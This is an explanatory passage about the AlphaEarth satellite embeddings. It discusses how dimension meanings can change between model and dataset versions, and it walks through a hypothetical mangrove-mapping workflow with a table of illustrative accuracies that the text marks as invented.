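These results show that dimensions can change position, but not how much they would in a new version of AlphaEarth. An update that started from the old parameters might keep most dimensions in place. Researchers who compare training runs usually match the units first. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, pairs hidden units by their incoming and outgoing weights. Outsiders can't do this for AlphaEarth because its weights are not public, but they could match dimensions by their values if Google published embeddings from two versions for the same pixels and year.

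Each image in the public dataset carries a model version and a separate dataset version, so users can notice when either changes. Google trained the current model, version 2.1, on over 10.1 million image sequences, up from 8.4 million for version 2.0. The catalogue reports that the update hardly affected performance, but equal performance wouldn't show that the axes of the two versions match, and the catalogue doesn't state whether they do.

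Dataset version 1.1, from November 2025, includes a new 2017 layer that uses additional radar images. A label checked on the old 2017 layer therefore needs to be checked again, even if the model is the same. Google promises at least a year's notice of changes in delivery, which would give users time to retest their labels.

Google's *Introducing Custom Satellite Embeddings, powered by AlphaEarth Foundations* announced a private preview in 2026 of embeddings for periods as short as five days. They have 64 bands, like the annual embeddings, but the announcement doesn't state whether band A26 means the same in both products. Even if the axes are identical, a label from annual data might fail on a five-day embedding, because a field that is green on average over the year can be bare during those five days.

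### Choosing dimensions for a mangrove map

Suppose a team wants to map the mangroves along a tropical coast every year and detect clearing. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues recommend dimensions A05 and A27 for coastal management, and their full list for mangroves also includes A10 and A53. However, they warn that a dimension's role may shift within a single region.

The team should first check the numbering, because the recommended pair may be numbered A04 and A26 in Google's dataset. Training a probe on each version of the pair takes minutes and would show which works better.

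Next, the team needs reference points from field visits or detailed aerial images, both for mangroves and for anything that resembles them. On this coast, mangroves may be hardest to separate from rainforest. Google's A26 follows tree cover in the United States, so it might separate mangroves from mudflats and open sea but not from other forest. Comparing A26's average values for mangroves, rainforest, marsh and water would test this and show whether high or low values indicate mangroves.

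The team can then train probes on part of the coast and test them on a stretch they have not seen. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Dimensions used | Accuracy on the unseen stretch |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 95% |
| The recommended pair | 84% |
| The study's list of four | 88% |
| The best four on the training stretch | 94% |
| Four at random, median of 200 draws | 87% |

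Under the study's own tolerance, a subset needs at least 93.1%. The labelled dimensions fall short of that on this coast, and the four that the global labels suggest are hardly better than a random choice. A different set of four is enough. If the study's list had reached 94%, the team could have used it for that year's map.

Detecting mangrove clearing requires a further test. If a map is 95% accurate each year and its errors are independent, 9.5% of pixels will seem to change between two years even if nothing has changed. Real errors often recur in the same places, which lowers this figure, but false changes could still outnumber real ones if only 1% of the mangroves disappear each year. The team should run its probe on plots that didn't change and on clearings with known dates. It should also save the reference points and repeat all the tests whenever the model version changes.

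Dropping dimensions would save the team little storage. A thousand square kilometres contain 10 million pixels, which take up 640 megabytes a year with all 64 dimensions and 40 megabytes with four. At that size, it is safer to keep all 64 and use the labels only to decide which dimensions to plot first.
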